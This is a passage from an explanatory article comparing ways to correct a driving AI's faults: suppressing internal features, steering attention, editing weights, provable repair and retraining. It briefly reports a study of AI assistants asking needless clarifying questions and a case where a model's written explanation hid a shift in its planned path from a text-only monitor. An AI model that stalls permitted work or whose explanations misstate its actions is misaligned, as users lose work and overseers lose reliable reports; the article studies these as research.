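When the unit is inactive, $z_i$ is zero, so suppressing it leaves the network unchanged. Like an output override, suppression therefore takes effect only under certain conditions, but the unit's activation determines those conditions, not the engineer.

### Which driving concepts have their own direction

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in models small enough to run on a car's computer. They rendered sets of street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was on the road. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity at each layer to distinguish the scenes. If a probe succeeds, the concept has its own direction at that layer.

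All six model versions had an internal feature for the presence of an object, and the probes for it were almost perfect at distances of 5 to 20 metres. None had a clear feature for a pedestrian's walking direction. One of the models had been fine-tuned for driving, but it showed much the same pattern.

The team then pushed the internal activity along a probe's direction while the model described the scene. A model that had mentioned a person crossing the road now described the road without one. This is close to what a targeted override should do, and the team judged that the rest of the descriptions stayed accurate. In that same example, however, the stop sign became a yield sign. The experiment also changed only what the models wrote. Kim and colleagues found that text and path depend on different parts of a driving model's later layers, so the driving might not change in the same way.

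Distance is a further problem for the overpass car. The probes became less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, and a pedestrian at 30 metres filled only 49 by 92 pixels of a high-definition image. A lorry is much larger than a pedestrian, but a car at motorway speed needs about 90 metres to stop, so it has to recognise the lorry from further away than any distance in this test.

Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish perceptual failures, in which no direction in the model's activity represents the needed information, from cognitive failures, in which the information is present but the model still answers wrongly. If the overpass car's network represents an empty shadow and a shadow with a lorry in it identically, its failure is perceptual, and zeroing the shadow unit would stop the car from braking for either. Suppression can work only if the lorry also activates something else that makes the car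 brake.

A direction can also serve several purposes. In the planner GTRS, for example, the "car ahead" signals also influence the traffic-light score. To trace such links, Motzkus and Bernhard first used the network's gradients to estimate every unit's influence on the scores. For the strongest candidates, they then replaced the unit's activity with its average over the dataset and measured how much each score changed. When they repeated the analysis with paths likely to hit the car in front, the "car ahead" units had a much stronger effect on the collision scores.

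Unit 58 is a "car ahead" unit that also influences the traffic-light score, so zeroing it could weaken the response that keeps the planner from hitting the car in front. Shared units like this are one argument for retraining the whole policy instead.

A narrower edit may be possible in GTRS because it calculates each score in a separate part of the network. Engineers could block unit 58's influence on the traffic-light score without changing its influence on the collision scores. Motzkus and Bernhard raise the possibility of such edits but do not report testing any.

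The opposite problem is that one concept may be spread over several units. Motzkus and Bernhard found multiple units for a car ahead, which differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. If the overpass car has five shadow units and the engineer zeroes only one, the car may keep braking.

Some signals may not exist in the planner at all. In iPad, a second planner the researchers examined, removing the rear camera's image did not change the units' activity. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM's data also ignore the rear camera. Such a planner would have no visual signal for a lorry following closely behind, so adjusting its existing units could not make it brake more gently in response to the lorry.

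### Zeroing three units in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard's main experiment is the most direct test of feature suppression in a driving model. They trained twelve autoencoders on the vectors that GTRS computes just before scoring its candidate paths, and chose one with 256 units, 64 of them active at a time, which reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the original vectors.

Their analysis of influences picked out unit 177, which had a negative influence on several scores. Units 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also affected several scores. They set all three to zero in every scene:

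| Score | Autoencoder inserted, nothing zeroed | Three units zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS (overall) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without any autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the gain over it was 0.069, not the 0.096 implied by the table. That is still a large improvement for a change that only sets three values to zero. The shortfall in the collision score shrank by two thirds, and the shortfall in the drivable-area score by half.

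The planner also had a lot of room for improvement. Its drivable-area score of 0.746 means that its path left the road in about a quarter of the scenes. The same treatment would help less with a planner that rarely left the road, and could do just as much harm.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the units for their effect on the scores and did not tie them to a particular situation that the planner handled badly, so the edit was not a targeted override in the strict sense. Without a defined scope, nobody can say whether behaviour outside it stayed the same. They also report averages, without counts of repaired scenarios and new failures. The average collision score could have risen even if the edit caused some new collisions.

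The choice of units may have inflated the result. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data and describe no separate set of scenes for choosing the units. If they used the same scenes for both, part of the gain could be luck, because some of the 256 units will look harmful by chance in any fixed set of scenes. NAVSIM also contains several moments from the same drives, so randomly picked test scenes would closely resemble those used to choose the units. Motzkus and Bernhard avoided this problem when they tested whether the code contained the car's speed, because they held out entire recorded drives for that test.

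The study's comparison of twelve autoencoders raises another doubt. Five were of the same basic type as the one chosen, and each reproduced more than 96% of the variation. With nothing suppressed, the planner's overall score ranged from 0.418 with one of these five to 0.552 with another. That spread is wider than the gain from zeroing the three units, and the highest score beat the original planner's. Evidently, small, unplanned disturbances at this layer can substantially raise or lower the score. The study reports no test of zeroing three randomly chosen units, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to units 177, 59 and 71.

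More cautious driving probably explains part of the gain. Progress fell by about 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the edited planner as more conservative. A car that travels a shorter distance in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road, enter the oncoming lane or reach another vehicle, so slower driving alone would tend to raise every score that improved. The edited planner scored 0.593, which is within the range of 0.44 to 0.69 that a car would score under the EPDMS formula by just stopping.

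The researchers' examples suggest that slower driving isn't the whole explanation, because the edited planner keeps to its lane where the original chose a riskier path that made more progress. To separate the two effects, they could have shortened the original planner's paths by the same 16% and scored them again. If that had produced most of the gain, a simple output override could have achieved it without an autoencoder.

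For the overpass car, the edit would have to make the planner less cautious, which is riskier. Several of GTRS's scores are highest when the network detects no evidence of a violation. The traffic-light score, for instance, peaks when there is no traffic light. Zeroing a unit that carries evidence of a hazard would therefore raise the scores of paths towards that hazard. If a dark lorry activates the same unit as a shadow, the edit would raise the score of the path into the lorry as well as the path through the shadow.

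### Whether a unit's label predicts its effect

An engineer might look for a unit that controls braking at red lights by finding one that becomes active at red lights. Gagvani and colleagues tested whether this works. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red in 193 front-camera pictures, add a pedestrian to 145 and add a stop sign to 46. The car's motion and intended route stayed the same, so any change in the units had to come from the picture. They then amplified the units that had responded most, one at a time, and measured how the planned braking changed.

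The change was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a unit's response to the edited pictures and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. A unit that reacts strongly to red lights may therefore have little effect on braking, or even reduce it.

Some units did have strong and reliable effects. Amplifying unit 137 steadily increased braking in all 64 scenes the team tried. But this unit belongs to a group that is most active when the car drives fast on a straight road, as in most motorway driving. Suppressing it might stop the overpass car from braking for shadows but also weaken its braking for stopped traffic.

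Observing the planner in unedited scenes was also an unreliable guide to what amplifying a unit would do. The team compared each unit's normal association with braking to the effect of amplifying that unit, and the directions agreed for 57% of units. For path curvature, they agreed for only 40%, so an engineer relying on the association would have predicted the wrong direction for most units.

All these experiments amplified units rather than suppressing them. Gagvani and colleagues say they do not assume that suppression would have the opposite effect. Their tests were also all open-loop.

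The same team also used the units without editing the network. They trained a small module to read the code and correct the planner's scores for its 50 candidate paths. This reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for a similar module that read the raw internal vector. The module works like an output override with access to the network's features. The gain is small, but the candidate paths stay the same.

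In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) also found that an internal change can have an unexpected effect. They altered attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the network's calculations, in Alpamayo-R1. When a separate detector identified a vehicle ahead, they added a constant $b$ to the attention scores of the image patches covering it. This multiplies the weight of those patches by $e^b$ before the network rescales all the weights to add up to one. At the highest setting, $b = 4$, the factor is about 55.

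In 50 computer-generated lane-change scenes, changing eight of the model's 36 layers at the highest setting moved the planned path by 17 cm on average over 6.4 seconds. The largest sideways shift in a single case was about 140 cm. When the researchers changed all 36 layers in five of the scenes, the average rose to 68 cm. They could measure such small shifts only by giving the edited and unedited runs the same random starting noise. In a smaller check with different noise, the unedited model's own paths differed by 3.2 metres on average.

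When Nagendra Prasad and colleagues emphasised a vehicle, the planned path tended to shift towards it. An engineer who emphasised a vehicle to gain more clearance would therefore have made the car plan to drive closer. They point out that the vehicle could be one to follow or an obstacle to avoid, and that emphasising it does not specify which. They did not try emphasising background or a different vehicle for comparison, so the shift may not depend on the vehicle at all. They also leave negative values of $b$, the nearest equivalent of suppression, to future work.

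The model's written explanation did not change in any of these runs. The researchers traced this to the software, which never applied the added constant to the step that writes the text. A safety monitor that read only the explanation would have missed a shift of more than a metre in the path.

### Evidence from closed-loop tests

Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop test in which suppressing a feature corrects a driving policy. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but they measured it on NAVSIM, and Yang and colleagues do not class either version of NAVSIM as a full closed-loop test.

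An earlier study did change a driving network's internal activity while the car was moving. Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), worked with policies that received map, lidar and vehicle data instead of camera images. They recorded every unit in the network over several drives, along with quantities such as the car's speed and its distance from the side of the road. For each quantity, they picked the unit whose activity rose and fell at the most similar frequencies:

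$$m_j = \arg\min_{u} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{Dis}_n(u, s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the quantity, $u$ is a unit, and $\text{Dis}_n$ is the difference between their frequency patterns in drive $n$. Fixing the chosen unit $m_j$ at a high or low value then made the car speed up, slow down or move sideways. A person watching the simulation triggered these manoeuvres by pressing keys.

The policies had learned to drive in light traffic, and the researchers tested them in denser traffic with cones and broken-down vehicles. On its own, one policy reached its destination in 75% of drives and averaged 3.37 collisions per drive. When a person triggered its units, it reached its destination in 95% of drives and averaged 0.05 collisions. A second policy, trained with a different algorithm, also improved from 75% to 95%, and its collisions fell from 5.75 to 0.80 per drive.

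This shows that changing a single unit can produce a useful manoeuvre in a closed loop. But a person decided when to change it, and people who drove the whole route themselves also succeeded 95% of the time, so much of the improvement may have come from human judgement. To correct the overpass car automatically, the engineer would need a way to make that decision without a person, which is the same problem as designing the gate for an output override. Li and colleagues also state that their method offers no theoretical guarantee of safety.

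*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that correcting a driving model's internal mistakes can improve its driving. The study examined how models represent the vehicles around them, including in near-collisions. When the researchers corrected a model's internal mispredictions about those vehicles, it could recover its plan and even avoid a collision. This supports treating the cause of an error. However, the researchers replaced wrong information with right information, whereas suppression only removes a signal. Correcting a misprediction also requires knowing the right prediction, which is much easier in an experiment than on the road.

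The most detailed closed-loop tests of suppression itself involve robot arms. Jin and colleagues zeroed single units in two robot policies while simulated arms carried out household tasks. They chose units that seemed important, so they expected performance to drop somewhat. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8%, while zeroing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The other policy, π0.5, has one part that interprets images and instructions and another that generates movements. Zeroing one unit in the first part lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points, but zeroing one of the selected units in the second part usually lowered it from 96.4% to almost zero.

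In OpenVLA and in the movement-generating part of π0.5, these edits reduced success almost equally on the tasks for which the researchers had selected the units and on other tasks. Jin and colleagues think the units are involved in movements that many tasks share. If braking works the same way in a driving policy, suppressing a unit selected for braking at overpasses could also affect braking at junctions and pedestrian crossings.

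Partial suppression was hard to control. As the researchers gradually turned a unit down, the robot kept working until its success rate collapsed within a narrow range of settings. Amplifying units sometimes worked better. In two tasks, turning up a single unit made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and it completed all 50 trials at that setting. One of those two units came from a random sample, not from the team's method of choosing units.

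Inserting an autoencoder could also do serious damage by itself. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's internal vector with a copy that preserved 99.5% of its variation, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. At an earlier layer, a copy that preserved 99.9% reduced the success rate to zero. Small errors in the copy changed the chosen movements and built up from step to step. In a typical failure, the robot almost stopped moving, so its camera picture no longer changed and it stayed stuck. The same treatment caused almost no loss of performance in π0.5, which produces continuous movements instead of choosing from a fixed set.

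GTRS lost only 0.028 points of EPDMS when Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their autoencoder. But errors have little time to build up in NAVSIM, because each plan runs for only four seconds. For the overpass car, adding only the difference made by the edit would avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error, though it would not make the shadow unit more specific to shadows.

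## The case for editing the weights

Feature suppression needs extra code that runs whenever the car is driving and turns down the shadow signal each time it appears. Engineers make a weight edit only once, and the car then needs no added gate, monitor or autoencoder. If the network holds something like "shadow ahead, so brake" as a separate entry, they could overwrite that entry and leave the rest alone.

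Researchers have tested this idea mostly on language models, where the entry is usually a fact, such as the city where a landmark is. The same mathematics would apply to a driving network, and it shows where side effects come from.

### Overwriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. Then they ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made its answer wrong, and restored the original vectors one at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's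 name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, so they treated one of the module's weight matrices, $W$, as a key-value store. The key $k$ is the input vector, which encodes the subject, and the value $v = Wk$ is the output vector, which carries the information retrieved about the subject.

To change a fact, they need a key and a new value. They obtain the key $k_*$ by averaging the incoming vector over about 50 short texts that end with the subject's name. They find the value $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. Then they change $W$ so that $k_*$ leads to $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to the pairs already stored:

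$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys commonly occur. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The formula also predicts what happens to every other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

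The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. Keys between these extremes receive part of the correction. For the overpass car, $k_*$ would be the vector that a shadow produces at some layer, and $v_*$ would be a value that makes the car hold its speed. If a dark lorry in the shadow produces nearly the same vector, the fraction is close to 1, and the car will also hold its speed as it approaches the lorry.

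An engineer would also have to decide where to read the key. Meng and colleagues read it at the last word of the subject's name in a sentence, but a camera image has no equivalent position. They also had not studied spatial or numerical knowledge, and driving depends on both.

ROME edited facts well by the standards of 2022. In 7,500 test edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a truth with a falsehood, the model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. To measure locality, Meng and colleagues checked whether the edits also changed answers about similar subjects, such as Robert Millikan's profession after an edit to Pierre Curie's. The true answer was still the more probable one in 75.4% of these cases, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reduced the figure to 40.4%.

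### Protecting chosen keys

ROME changes one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT writes thousands by balancing the error on new key-value pairs against the error on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) argues that this balance favours the new facts and that the damage to old ones builds up. Its method restricts the edit to directions orthogonal to the old keys.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to protect. Fang and colleagues took them from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. A matrix $P$ removes from any vector the part that lies along directions used by those keys, so $PK_0 = 0$. If engineers multiply a planned change $\Delta$ by $P$ before adding it to the weights, then

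$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's output for every protected key stays exactly as it was, however large $\Delta$ is.

The protected keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys' activity along it falls below a small threshold. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a model with eight billion parameters, AlphaEdit had changed 98.9% of the target facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score for similar subjects had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is better than MEMIT's 51.6% but still a large loss for a method designed to preserve existing knowledge. The Wikipedia sample probably did not cover the keys for many of those neighbouring facts well.

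For the overpass car, engineers could build $K_0$ from recordings of ordinary driving, including some with dark lorries. If the shadow's key almost coincided with a protected lorry's key, $Pk_*$ would be close to zero, so the edit would have little effect and the car would keep braking for shadows. This failure is much better than ROME's because engineers would find it at once by testing on the original recordings. However, the method protects the car's response only to hazards that someone thought to include in $K_0$.

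### Side effects close to the edit

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and tests for them with a benchmark of several thousand edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as that man's sibling, but its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same.

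The results cover only edits that had taken hold and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy across the editing methods and models ranged from 38% to 66%. On GPT-2 XL, the edits also damaged other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. The model still correctly answered 37.6% of questions about those facts after a ROME edit and 39.1% after a MEMIT edit.

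These results are much worse than those of the 2022 test, where similar subjects lost less than three points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since Cohen and colleagues required the model to produce the right answer, while Meng and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two answers. Meng and colleagues also asked about other people, whereas Cohen and colleagues asked about the person whose entry had just changed.

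Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. In 73% to 80% of those failures, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer, rather than keeping its old answer.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes spread mainly to whatever lies close to the edited fact inside the model, which fits the ROME formula. What lies close may differ from what people would call related. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that later research treats spreading the wanted changes and containing the unwanted ones as separate problems. Both arise with the overpass car, whose correction should extend to the shadow of a sign gantry but not to a tunnel entrance with a queue inside. An engineer can list the situations that look similar to a person more easily than those the network represents similarly.

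### Repeated edits and stricter tests

A company that edits its driving policy once will probably want to do so again. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments, confirmed the main results up to the original limit of 3,000 edits, and then continued far beyond it. After 5,000 edits, the four models they tested preferred the new fact over the old one in only 48% to 49% of cases, about what guessing would give. LLaMA3's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model also became worse at judging which requests to refuse. But one older model, GPT-J, was back at 97.8% on its edited facts after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this recovery was genuine.

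Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The failure on Gemma-2 was traced to a normalisation step after the edited module, which rescales the change and so upsets the calculation behind it. Driving networks also vary a good deal in such details, so a method that works on one planner may fail on another.

A driving team would not need thousands of edits soon, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that even single edits often fail. The study took questions that a model had answered wrongly, applied one edit to correct each, and then let the model answer normally. Six editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

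The difference came mostly from how those studies tested the edited models. Many used teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicts each next word, so one mistake can't lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang, Sun and colleagues let an edited model continue until it stopped on its own, it often gave the right answer and then repeated itself or added false statements. In one comparison, removing the length limit alone reduced ROME's success rate from 95% to 48%.

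Driving research has the same problem with open-loop tests, which reset the car at every frame, much as teacher forcing returns the model to the correct answer after every word. An edit to a driving policy could look nearly perfect on recorded frames and still fail when the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

In the tests, single edits mostly preserved unrelated answers, but repeated edits did not. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate was about 10%. ROME's was at most 0.1%, and models edited with it answered no more than 3% of the unrelated questions correctly. Yang, Sun and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which has had better results. However, Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit often wrote incoherent text while their probability scores looked fine, although the researchers could not rule out a software fault.

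### Whether finding the cause shows where to edit

ROME is based on the idea that engineers should find where a model stores a fact and edit it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, it measured how strongly the tracing method pointed to a given layer and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

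ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably reflects its failure at the last layer. Even so, if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is no evidence that the engineers have found the cause. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached the same conclusion by calculating the best possible edit at a given location. They found that edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

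These studies test whether an edit works. For a car, it matters at least as much whether an edit in the right place does less damage elsewhere. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested this in language models by editing a behaviour instead of a fact. The models acted as assistants that asked needless questions. When told to send the draft addressed to Sam, a model would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one such draft was in view.

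A needless question is like a needless stop, because either response would be right in other circumstances. The researchers built pairs of scenarios with identical instructions. The request was clear in one scenario of each pair and ambiguous in the other, just as a shadow may be empty or have a lorry in it.

They first found the layers where shifting the internal activity along one direction made the model act instead of asking a question. They then trained a small set of additional weights in those layers only, using corrected examples mixed with examples of good behaviour. For comparison, they also trained additional weights across all layers on the same data. To pass, an edit had to remove at least half of the cases in which a simulated supervisor stepped in and halve the cost of supervision. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions and no more than five points on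 a general test.

On Qwen2.5, one of the five model families, the local edit passed in all three main runs and cut the cost of supervision by 84% to 86%. Training all layers failed each time on that family because the model stopped asking too many of the justified questions. On three other families, the local edit failed and training all layers passed. The local edit made the new behaviour unconditional in two of them, Gemma-2 and Mistral-Nemo, and made the third ask fewer justified questions. On the fifth family, the result changed from run to run. Zavattari and colleagues had written down a rule for predicting which models would suit a local edit, and later revised it, but both versions failed.

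An edited assistant that acts on an ambiguous request makes the same kind of error as a car that drives on although something is there, which is the error that matters most in the overpass case. The experiment shows that a local edit can avoid this error. It also suggests that nobody can yet predict whether a particular edit will, so engineers would have to test each policy separately and retest each new version.

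### Edits stored beside the model

Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and keep the corrections in an added module. They fall between a weight edit and an output override because they act inside the network but apply the correction only to some inputs. GRACE stores internal vectors from the edited examples, each with a replacement output. When a new input produces a vector close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the corresponding output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. WISE keeps an edited copy of one layer next to the original and selects which one to use for each input.

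Both appear in ADS-Edit, the benchmark for driving models. Wang, Fang and colleagues built it from three collections of questions about road scenes, shown as short videos, as views from several cameras or as single pictures. The questions cover what is visible, what traffic rules mean and what the driver should do. They edited two general vision-language models, one question at a time, and scored the answers both with teacher forcing and by letting the model answer freely. For LLaVA-OneVision, the results in per cent were these:

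| Method | Target case, teacher forcing | Target case, free answer | Similar scene, teacher forcing | Similar scene, free answer | Unrelated picture, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 89.5 | 28.2 | 45.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.1 | 76.0 | 95.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| AdaLora (a light form of fine-tuning) | 78.0 | 56.7 | 75.8 | 53.3 | 69.7 |
| Right answer placed in the prompt | 94.3 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 79.1 |

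Under teacher forcing, GRACE corrected every target case and changed no unrelated answers, but it scored only about 28% on similar scenes. Both the low score and the lack of side effects occur because its stored vectors match so few new inputs that the edit rarely has any effect. With this edit, a car that brakes at overpasses would no longer brake in the recordings the engineers had used, but it would mostly keep braking at other bridges. WISE generalized to similar scenes much better, but its success on the target cases fell from 99% to 76% when the model answered freely, the same kind of drop that Yang, Sun and colleagues had found. On the other model, Qwen2-VL, it fell from 94% to 63%.

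Putting the right answer in the prompt worked best for free-form answers, as a similar method had for Cohen and colleagues. This would help a car little, because the right answer would have to be available before the car reached the bridge.

The unrelated questions are not about driving, so WISE's 82.8% does not show whether the model would still recognise a lorry. The score may even make the method look better than it is. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that questions drawn from a wide range of topics are a poor test for damage, because damage is most likely in cases closely related to the edit. For a driving edit, those cases are other driving scenes.

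ADS-Edit also leaves out data on vehicle paths, so its edits change only what a model answers, not where a car goes. Wang, Fang and colleagues assumed that the part of the model that processes images was reliable and edited only the language part. A model that can't distinguish a shadow from an obstacle violates that assumption. Although they hadn't edited the image part, they noticed that the model had become worse at understanding images.

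### Provable repair

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers one layer's output for old keys. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of software, have worked on guarantees that cover the network's final output in the situations the repair is meant to fix.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, rely on a property of common networks. Each unit in such a network is either on or off for a given input, and while the pattern of on and off stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input. Changing the weights normally changes the pattern too, which makes the effects hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore split the network in two. One copy of the weights stays frozen and decides which units are on. The other calculates the output, and engineers may change one of its layers. The output then depends linearly on the change $\Delta$, and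 the repair becomes a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad A_i\, N_{\Delta}(x_i) \le b_i \ \text{ for every key point } x_i$$

$N_\Delta$ is the repaired network, and $A_i$ and $b_i$ express the constraint on its output at $x_i$. The method can also repair a region with infinitely many inputs. It only has to check the corners of each linear piece of the network within that region, because a requirement that holds at the corners holds everywhere between them.

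Most tests of such methods use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *SpecRepair* (2021) describes it as 45 small networks that each take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Researchers have written ten safety properties for the system. One requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest, and so worst, score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property.

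Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network across entire regions of its inputs in under thirty seconds by reducing those regions to more than 150,000 key points. An earlier method had repaired three points after running for days. Their method finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that makes the network meet the requirement everywhere in those regions.

The linear program does not constrain the network's outputs for inputs outside the region. Minimising the change to the weights does not necessarily minimise the change in behaviour, so engineers have to measure any loss of accuracy elsewhere after the repair. REASSURE, which Fu and Li presented in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2022), limits these side effects by adding a small patch network that acts on the linear piece containing the faulty input and fades out quickly beyond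 its edges. However, each repair may cover very little of the input space because the linear pieces can be small. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) took a simpler approach and corrected chosen sets of wrongly classified ACAS Xu inputs by changing only the last layer.

For networks that advise aircraft, it is at least feasible to measure how a repair affects behavior elsewhere. The 2023 study of counterexample-guided repair compared the original and repaired networks on a grid of more than 24 million points, roughly the number produced by taking thirty values for each of five input variables. With ten variables, the same spacing would require about 590 trillion points. A camera image has millions of variables, so no grid could cover the scenes that a driving policy might encounter.

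The larger obstacle is describing the region of inputs. For ACAS Xu, "far away and much slower" translates into limits on three inputs, the distance and the two speeds, but nobody can write "a shadow with nothing in it" as limits on pixel values. The method would better suit planners that receive objects' positions and speeds, though the overpass fault cannot arise in those planners. No published work appears to have extended these guarantees to a policy that drives from camera images.

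Engineers could still use the linear program with a finite list of recordings. They would require the repaired policy to hold its speed in every recorded shadow and to brake at least as hard as before in every recording of a stopped vehicle. If the program found a solution, the policy would be guaranteed to meet both requirements on those recordings, but not on new footage. If the policy's internal vectors for a shadow and a lorry were identical at the chosen layer, the program would have no solution, and the engineers would know before driving the car that no change to that layer could separate the two.

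## The case for retraining instead of correcting piece by piece

If a network represents in the same way an empty shadow and a shadow with a lorry in it, it needs training to tell them apart. Supporters of retraining think most unwanted habits similarly share their causes with behaviour that engineers want to keep, even if each habit looks like a single rule from outside. In GTRS, for example, the "car ahead" unit also affects the traffic-light score. Supporters would therefore change the training data or the reward, retrain the whole policy and repeat all the tests.

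### What Tesla and Wayve engineers say

In a conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued against correcting a driving model piece by piece. He wants a single large model that learns from all the data at once, to avoid a "whack-a-mole problem where if you fix one thing, something else breaks". Tesla's network reduces roughly two billion tokens (small units of input, mostly from cameras) to about two, the next steering and acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a false cause. Elluswamy's example was a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. When the car makes a mistake, engineers can check the model's other outputs, such as its 3D reconstruction of the scene, to see what it got wrong, and then correct the model, for instance with reinforcement learning.

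In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he argued that braking is very hard to write as code because how early and how hard a car should brake depends on its speed, the situation and what people find comfortable. An engineer who overrides braking at an overpass still has to write some of that code.

Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, took a similar view in a November 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He called it naive to expect engineers to be able to point to "a single thing that causally made the outcome occur" in a complex intelligent machine. Wayve looks for scenarios its system handles poorly and focuses training on them. Kendall also said hybrids of rules and learning often combine the worst of both.

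To fix the overpass car by retraining, engineers would collect recordings of many cars passing under bridges, with and without stopped vehicles, add them to the training data and retrain the policy. They would then test the new policy on the old failures. Tesla runs such tests with a second neural network that generates what all eight cameras would show as the car moves, so the new policy can drive differently from the old one. In one replay, the old policy had passed too close to a pedestrian, and the new one started steering away much earlier. The 2025 talk showed this fix but gave no count of new failures elsewhere. Neither man claims that retraining avoids them. Elluswamy said that even a single model needs good evaluation to catch such failures before release, and Kendall listed finding regressions among the problems that still need research.

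Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving lorry company Aurora, used the same metaphor to argue the opposite. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024), he predicted that developers of pure end-to-end systems would end up playing whack-a-mole. For example, a policy that imitates people will roll through stop signs, so someone has to add code to its output to make it stop. Aurora instead builds clear traffic laws into the system as fixed constraints and lets it learn the rest. Waymo's Thirumalai similarly told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate and that nobody can hit "refresh" on a moving car. All four men are defending the design their own company sells, so the experiments are better evidence of whether a single behaviour can be separated from the others.

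### Braking for a cue that only accompanies braking

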